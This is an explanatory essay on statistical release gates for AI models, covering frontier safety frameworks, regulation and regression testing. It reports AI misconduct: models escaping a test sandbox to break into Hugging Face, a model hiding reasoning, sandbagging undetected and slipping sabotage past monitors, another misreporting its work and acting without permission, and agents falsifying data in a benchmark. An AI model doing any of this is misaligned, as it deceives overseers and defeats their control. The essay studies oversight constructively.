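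A company can also detect smaller differences between models without adding questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a score into two parts. *Prediction noise* arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and *data noise* arises because another equally good set of questions would give a different score. HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 problems. If two models score about 50% on it and a company compares only their totals, the gap must be 11 points to be statistically significant. If the company compares them question by question and averages several answers to each, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. Repeating the test can't reduce data noise, though, and a team that checks only how much its score varies between reruns won't detect it.

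### Forty gates at once

Suppose a sound model faces 40 independent gates, each with a 5% chance of blocking it by mistake. It passes them all with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the company blocks it 87% of the time. If the gates always made their mistakes together, the company would block it only 5% of the time. The rate for real gates is presumably somewhere in between, since many share prompts, graders or software.

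Clinical statisticians have studied the same kind of rule, formally called the *intersection-union test*. For some diseases, including migraine and Alzheimer's disease, regulators require a drug to show an effect on each of several measures, called *co-primary endpoints*. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes this decision as "all-or-none" and notes that it needs no adjustment for the number of tests.

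A model is unacceptable if it breaches at least one standard. Suppose it breaches the standard on self-harm, and the self-harm test passes such models at most 5% of the time. To be released, the model has to pass that test and all the others. Passing all of them can't be more likely than passing that one, so the chance of a false pass is at most 5%. This holds for any number of gates, whether or not their results are correlated.

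Requiring a pass on every gate increases false blocks. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the example of a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, and so a 64% chance of detecting both. With 40 such endpoints, a drug that worked on all of them would succeed about once in 7,500 trials.

Loosening every gate because a bad model is unlikely to pass them all by luck makes it easier for a model that breaches only one standard to get through. If each of two independent gates passed bad models 22% of the time, a model that breached both standards would get through only 5% of the time, but a model that breached just one could get through up to 22% of the time.

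Larger tests are a better answer. According to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, a trial that needs 64 participants per group for one endpoint needs 83 for two co-primary endpoints to keep an 80% chance of success. The required test size grows slowly as the number of gates rises. For a sound model to pass 40 independent gates 95% of the time, each gate must have a false block rate of about 0.13%. By the standard approximation, reaching that rate takes only about twice as many test cases per gate as a 5% rate, with the same protection against false passes. An AI company can often double a test by running it for longer, without the extra recruitment that doubling a clinical trial requires.

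### Rerunning a failed test

A quicker way to deal with false blocks is to rerun failed tests, as software teams often do when a test gives inconsistent results. But reruns also help bad models pass. If a bad model has a 20% chance of passing on each try and the company accepts the first pass in five tries, the model has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of getting through. Drug trials have the same problem when success on any one of several measures is enough. The FDA calculates that a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of a lucky result on each of ten independent measures has about a 22% chance of at least one.

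With 40 gates and a 5% false block rate at each, allowing one rerun per gate cuts the chance of blocking a sound model from 87% to 10%. It also raises the bad model's chance of passing the gate it should fail from 20% to 36%.

The company can avoid most of this trade-off by fixing the number of runs in advance and counting all of them. If it runs each test five times and requires at least three passes, the bad model passes the gate about 6% of the time. A sound model with a 5% chance of failing each run fails a given gate 0.1% of the time, and has less than a 5% chance of failing at least one of the 40 gates. This requires five times as much testing.

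These figures assume that every run is independent. If the company reuses the same prompts, a model that passed because the prompts happened to suit it will probably pass again, no matter how many times the company runs the test. Using new prompts for each run avoids this. If engineers adjust the model between attempts, they may also end up choosing the version that best fits the test.

### One right answer or sixteen

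Users usually see one answer, and they don't get to choose the best of several. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models handle easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four versions of one task. The researchers ran every prompt six times and used the results to calculate three figures for each model:

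| Requirement | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries across a family | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| All 16 answers right, four for each version | 86% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

A company could truthfully report any of these as its model's score. Small differences between models on a single try also grow when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

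If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and half from prompts it sometimes got wrong. Repeated runs catch the second kind, and rewording the task helps catch the first. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. A gate that used one wording and one answer per task would miss many of these failures.

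Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one earlier model had already failed, so the 86% doesn't predict how often these models fail in everyday use. People answered only about 91% of the original prompts correctly. The test measures competence rather than safety, but consistency matters at least as much for safety, because someone looking for harmful help can keep asking. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 16 times has a 28% chance of getting at least one answer.

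### When a test gives no result

Some test runs produce no usable answer, because the connection drops, a filter blocks the response, or the model reaches its length limit. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test conversations finish without a failure and the other ten crash. If the company ignores those ten, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the model would have misbehaved in all ten, its measured failure rate would be 1%. The crashes may not be random, since very long conversations are more likely to hit the length limit and the model may also be more likely to misbehave in them.

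Kelly and colleagues counted every missing answer, including refusals, as a failure, because the tasks were harmless and models had no good reason to refuse. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0% but had little effect on the ranking, because 95% of all failures were wrong answers.

On a safety test, refusing a harmful request is the right response, so counting a failed call as a refusal makes the model look safer. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) compared ten models using 840 calls, of which 46 failed, including 17 of the 84 to Claude Opus 4.7. Eslamimehr didn't count the failed calls as refusals or fill in the missing scores, and gave no overall score to the two models that did not have judged results for every risk area. The paper also proposes a release rule that keeps a model offline unless every risk estimate is within its limit, every required approval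 is in place and the authorization has not expired.

A release gate must give a yes or a no, and without evidence the answer should be no, even though "no score" is a sensible result in a research paper. A company can rerun crashed conversations if it defined what counts as a crash before anyone saw the results. Any conversation still missing after that should count as a failure, and a missing test should block the release. These rules have little downside when the test software is reliable. Kelly and colleagues lost only 5 of 58,752 runs to errors in their own test system.

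### Ten small losses

As with the lexicographic semiorder, any gate that tolerates a small loss relative to the last version can let small losses add up. Suppose a company accepts an update if its safety score is no more than two points below the last version's, and each of ten updates lowers the score by one point. With large enough tests, every update passes, and the score falls from 99 to 89, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 11%. A fixed pass mark of 99 would have stopped the first update, and a mark of 95 would have stopped the fifth.

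Medical researchers call this kind of comparison a *non-inferiority trial*. They choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and approve the new treatment only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for the difference is inside that margin. This puts the burden of proof on the new treatment, but it protects only against a large loss in one step. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how small losses can add up over several trials, which trial statisticians call *biocreep*. A slightly worse treatment wins approval and becomes the comparison for the next trial, which can then let in a treatment that is slightly worse again.

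Careful margins don't prevent slow decline. Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's effect. If each new drug were compared only with the one before and kept exactly half of its effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin doesn't prevent treatments from getting worse on average.

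Poor testing makes biocreep more likely. As *Through the looking glass* explains, a trial that can't tell a good treatment from a bad one usually fails to show that a new drug is better, but may well show that it is "no worse". According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI safety test has the same weakness if its prompts are so easy that every version passes, or its grader is so erratic that good and bad versions get similar scores.

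The usual remedy is to compare every new version with one fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo. In the example of the ten updates, a two-point margin measured from the original version would block the third update, which would have lowered the score to 96.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated both approaches for software that diagnoses disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update had to be better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In the first simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the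 other, alternating which measure fell. Comparing each version with the last approved one let both measures fall from about 79% to 72%, while comparing it with the original kept both near 78%. Every update offered a gain alongside its loss, so this decline also came from small trade-offs adding up.

The drawback of a fixed reference appeared when the original version was weak. In the second simulation, the software started at about 70% on both measures, improved at first, and then alternately worsened and improved. When new versions were compared with the original, almost any version that beat the starting point passed, and the software ended at about 75%. Comparing them with the last approved version preserved more of the gains, and the software ended at 80%.

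Feng and colleagues therefore also tried comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, using stricter tests to limit the number of bad approvals. This prevented the slide in the first simulation and kept the gains in the second, but it was slower to approve good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, the software's average specificity over the whole period was 75.3%, against 77.0% when the researchers compared each proposal only with the last approved version.

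An old reference can also become a poor basis for comparison. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists a "constancy assumption" among the conditions for a valid trial, meaning that the comparison treatment works as well now as it did in earlier trials. AI companies have an advantage because they can keep a frozen copy of the old model and run it alongside the new one on today's prompts. But they have to pay to keep the copy working, and they need fresh prompts as people find new uses for the model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods for preventing biocreep only control errors if the data keep coming from the same population.

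For an AI company, the best protection is probably to set a fixed minimum for each safety measure and also compare each new version with the best earlier version on that measure. Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic rule handling the updates in between.

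## Release conditions at AI companies and who can waive them

AI companies leave more to expert review than Feng and colleagues suggest. Under their policies on severe risks, companies use test scores to help determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but people judge whether its safeguards are good enough. How such a policy works as a decision rule depends on who those people are and what happens if the safeguards fall short.

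### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not cover sycophancy. OpenAI uses the framework to track models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

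Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset "indicative threshold." In one test for Critical biological ability, a model predicts how mutations change a protein's function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to know where to set the threshold. A score above the threshold doesn't automatically trigger the gate. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews all the evidence, including any doubts about the tests, and can ask for deeper research before it decides.

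OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same condition also applies during development, even if the company plans no release. The advisory group considers how capable the model is, how someone could use it to cause harm, how well the safeguards did in testing, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

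For misuse, the framework accepts three kinds of argument that a safeguard is good enough. The model may reliably refuse to help, monitoring may catch attackers in time, or only trustworthy people may have access. OpenAI needs at least one of these for each known route to harm:

for every known route: reliable refusal, or effective monitoring, or trusted users only

A company must address every route to harm, as under a conjunctive rule, but for each route, a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. This is sensible because a model that only a few vetted researchers can use may not need to resist every jailbreak.

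The word "sufficiently" is harder to defend because the framework gives no figures, which leaves OpenAI's staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. xAI has published a number for one behaviour, dishonesty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that "sufficiently minimize" would describe the right standard at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify the standard for High. The critique concludes that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". No single number could describe how well a set of safeguards will hold up against attackers who keep changing their methods, but OpenAI could still publish indicative thresholds for its safeguards, as it already does for dangerous abilities, where thresholds are also hard to set.

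OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. They can act without the group's participation. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can review a release decision, and the board can reverse it.

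The framework already lets the chief executive release a model against the group's advice, so doing so would arguably not require a waiver. In practice, OpenAI can release a High model if its chief executive judges the safeguards sufficient and the board doesn't overrule him. According to the critique, nobody inside the company would succeed in stopping its leaders. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to override the group quietly but doesn't prevent it.

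### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put a heavier burden of proof on the company, at least up to version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. If a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, staff had to show that the new model was unlikely to have reached a capability threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold and apply the next set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level.

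The same month, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3, with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model.

Under version 2.2, if the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model, replace it with one below the threshold, and stop training equally capable models until its security was good enough. The same two people made the final decision on releases. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but they didn't need the trust's consent.

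Anthropic could also change its Responsible Scaling Policy with the board's approval. Version 2.2 no longer required Level 3 security to stop theft by the most sophisticated insiders. This change came about a week before Anthropic released Opus 4 under that standard. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Before launching a model that reaches one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a detailed argument that the risks are under control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the standard as reducing risks to "manageable levels". The third version of the framework, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. It also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that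 could greatly speed up AI research. An update in April 2026 added lower Tracked Capability Levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Under Meta's original Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, staff first describe a catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, then ask how much a model would contribute to it. If the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company stops development. If the model would help significantly without being enough on its own, Meta doesn't release it until mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level.

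| Policy | Trigger | Condition | Who decides | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Significantly increases an existing severe risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive | No release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Creates a new kind of severe threat | Same condition, during development as well | Chief executive | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
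| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Company can't show that the model is below a threshold | Next AI Safety Level, or equivalent interim measures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Withdraw the model and pause training |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Risks at "manageable levels" | Internal governance body | No launch |
| Meta, 2025 | Model would significantly help cause a catastrophe | Risk reduced to moderate | Senior leaders | No release; at the highest level, no further development |

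These rules are all non-compensatory in the sense that none allows a company to release a dangerous model merely because it is very good at mathematics. But they use words like "sufficient", "manageable" and "moderate", so people judging a model's safeguards could still take its usefulness into account, and an outside reader could not tell whether they had.

### What a rival's release can change

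A company may also ask whether its caution makes any difference. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model from a competitor, blocking a release may deprive users of large benefits and prevent very little harm. A release's *marginal risk* is how much it adds to the total danger.

The Preparedness Framework has a clause on this, which some press accounts shortened to a statement that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model. The full text is narrower. It covers a case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on these conditions:

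- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes most of this but leaves out the promise to share information. Outsiders would need that information to check that OpenAI's safeguards were still stronger. The critique of the framework supports the clause overall. Its author doesn't trust OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer, but thinks a public promise to do so is better than none, and that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

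The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very few. Most of the protection then comes from the first condition, but small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a severe attack each year, and weaker safeguards at another company would add 0.1 percentage points. That increase is small next to the existing danger, but if ten companies make the same decision, the chance rises to 3%. This is the same problem as biocreep, except that the losses add up across companies instead of successive versions.

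OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The text includes no weight for this factor and no requirement to acknowledge it publicly. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without triggering any of the three conditions.

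The framework's definition of dangerous ability is better in this respect. For biology, the High threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model isn't rated less dangerous when competitors release similar ones.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a looser clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't promise to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if others adopted similar ones. Meta needs no separate clause because its test covers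 only what a model would "uniquely" enable, which excludes anything a competitor's model already makes possible.

The marginal argument is strongest when a rival's dangerous model is freely downloadable, since nobody can recall it and defenders may need equally good tools. The argument is much weaker when the rival offers the model only through its own service, because the rival or a government could still restrict access. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases.

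Companies would have less need for such clauses if they all faced the same gate. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the leading AI companies signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier in August 2026. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in ability, as Constantin describes it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This is still a proposal, and a company that doubted its rivals were complying would have the same reason as before to relax its own rules.

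### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Critical gate had its first real use in August 2026, when the company was already dealing with a security failure. In July it had disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment during a test of hacking ability and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, which was still in development, was not one of those models.

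On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It also told the US government that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

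On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety work. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

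*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's later account, attributes only some of these measures to the capability threshold. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to secure the systems OpenAI uses for training. The larger runs that OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions of Astra. The Critical finding led OpenAI to tighten security, pause work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and delay Astra's release. Smaller-scale training continued.

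It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 it promised a revision, but its announcements of Astra's rating and release mention no new version.

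Development of Astra clearly slowed, but it didn't halt. In OpenAI's defence, in early August it knew only that the model might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had set out new requirements for security and for the model's behaviour, so it could argue that it no longer had a reason to halt. The instruction also requires OpenAI only to specify adequate safeguards, not to prove that they work. However, the framework's published safeguard standards were for High models, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the new requirements amount to a Critical standard.

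### What the delay cost and how OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI said that the new security standards took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't put a figure on the delay. Its only figure was for monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, although this varied widely between tasks. On August 18, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting for secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety research to them first.

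OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged this restriction would keep some businesses and government agencies from using Astra to repair weaknesses in their own systems.

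OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Much of the evidence compared Astra with the existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak attempts to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

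These are large improvements, but a comparison with Sol can't show that Astra is safe enough. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so each failure could do more harm, and it still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the jailbreaks. OpenAI had other protections, including classifiers and limits on who could use the most advanced functions, so one successful jailbreak prompt wouldn't be enough for an attacker. OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. Six days after the release, it added a note to the system card saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

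Astra did worse than Sol on one safety measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers, and less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could avoid detection, and it could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because the model did these things under instruction and was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

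Here, better behaviour made up for weaker oversight, so one kind of safety offset another. That is easier to defend than letting better mathematical ability make up for a safety failure. But the two measures aren't independent, because a model that can hide what it is doing can also get better results on tests of its behaviour than it should.

Under the Preparedness Framework, if a High or Critical model has the "ability and propensity" to undermine its safeguards, a potential response is to require safeguards that work even when the model tries to undermine them. Astra had shown the ability, but mostly when testers asked for it, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the model had not shown the propensity.

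### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra outright. The model had been due in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

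A model had become better at what users want but worse in its behaviour, and this time, unlike at the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI based its decision on the behaviour. That is consistent with its 2025 promise to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It is also evidence against the critique's bleakest reading, that the company's commitments would never constrain it.

The decision is weaker evidence of a fixed gate. The accounts give no failure rate that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded, and Beaumont describes OpenAI as needing to balance the model's persistence against unauthorized behaviour, which sounds more like a trade-off than a fixed limit. The decision also came at a time of unusual public pressure, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so a decision made under less pressure would be a better test.

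### Who can check a company or stop it

In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a gate that does not let capability gains offset safety failures. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance what level of systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm across society) is acceptable, with a safety margin. They may then develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable by that definition. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks, or restrict or withdraw the model.

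The Code lets companies choose their own definitions of words like "acceptable", but they must commit to them before they have a finished model to defend. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers such models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

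California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one with exact pass marks. The wording of OpenAI's framework mattered a great deal in a dispute over its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

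The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices meet the new requirements of California's law and the EU Code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

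The clearest case of outside force came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which weren't written for AI releases, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models didn't return until July 1. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice.

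This gate is much firmer than any in a company's own policy, because the chief executive can't waive it. But a gate also needs a known standard. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. Developers therefore can't tell in advance what would get a model blocked, and the public can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to each company.

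Independent evaluators working inside a company can examine its models more closely, but they cannot block a release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive still decides whether to release a model.

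METR had already shown what such a review can add. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In October, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

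METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have learned that the risk was low, but not that the main reason for the low risk would disappear as the models improved.

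## How models come to fit a fixed set of tests

A company learns less from a set of tests the longer it uses them to choose and repair its models. It still has good reason to keep old tests, because an update can raise a model's average score while making it fail questions it used to answer correctly.

### Why companies keep old tests

Researchers speak of a *negative flip* when the old model gets a case right and the new one gets it wrong, and of a *positive flip* when the reverse happens. Counted as shares of all test cases, flips account for any change in accuracy:

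new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

A rise from 90% to 92% could mean that the update fixed 2% of cases and broke none, or that it fixed 9% and broke 7%. In the second case, seven of every eight errors after the update are new.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure for software that labels pictures. They compared two copies of one network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test pictures, so replacing one with the other would turn about 5.2% from right to wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same with BERT, an early language model. When they retrained it, changing only the random seed, accuracy moved by less than a point on each of four tasks, but 2.3% to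 4.2% of cases went from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more of these negative flips when the new model is only slightly better than the old one, as is usual in a routine update.

Some apparent flips are only noise between runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. In physics, more questions got worse than better. A single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. In a comparison of two Qwen models, chance could explain the number of questions that got worse.

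The losses can be much larger. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, using the same prompt. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, 2.3% of all judgments went from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. That 28.0% is nearly half of the judgments GPT-4o Mini had got right. Companies also use language models to grade safety tests, so changing the grader can change a safety score even when the model under test stays the same.

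Safety can also get worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios that pressure an AI agent to reach a target it can meet by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial can fill its quota by changing ineligible patients' lab results. GPT-5.1 committed serious violations in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. The rate rose in four of nine model families and fell in the other five, but only the rises for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than sampling noise.

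A company has to rerun its old test cases to find out which ones an update broke, because these failures are hard to predict. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict them for six updates of open models. The old model's confidence helped on multiple-choice questions, where it had often been unsure of the questions that it got right and the updated model got wrong. On programming tasks, confidence was little better than guessing, and no other signal worked everywhere.

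A release gate usually can't require a new model to pass every test in a regression suite. If Yan and colleagues had built a suite from 1,000 pictures that their first network labelled correctly, their second network would have failed about 66 of them despite being equally accurate. They could reduce these failures by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In a similar experiment, this cut negative flips (cases the old network got right and the new one got wrong) from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Because some remained, a rule of zero failures makes sense only for cases where a single failure would be serious.

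### When test items leak into training

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including published tests. If a model has seen a test's questions and answers, its score partly reflects memory. Researchers call this *contamination*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of unfamiliar situations but never in situations it saw during training. If half of a safety test was in the training data, the measured rate of misbehavior is 1%, and the model may pass a gate that it should fail.

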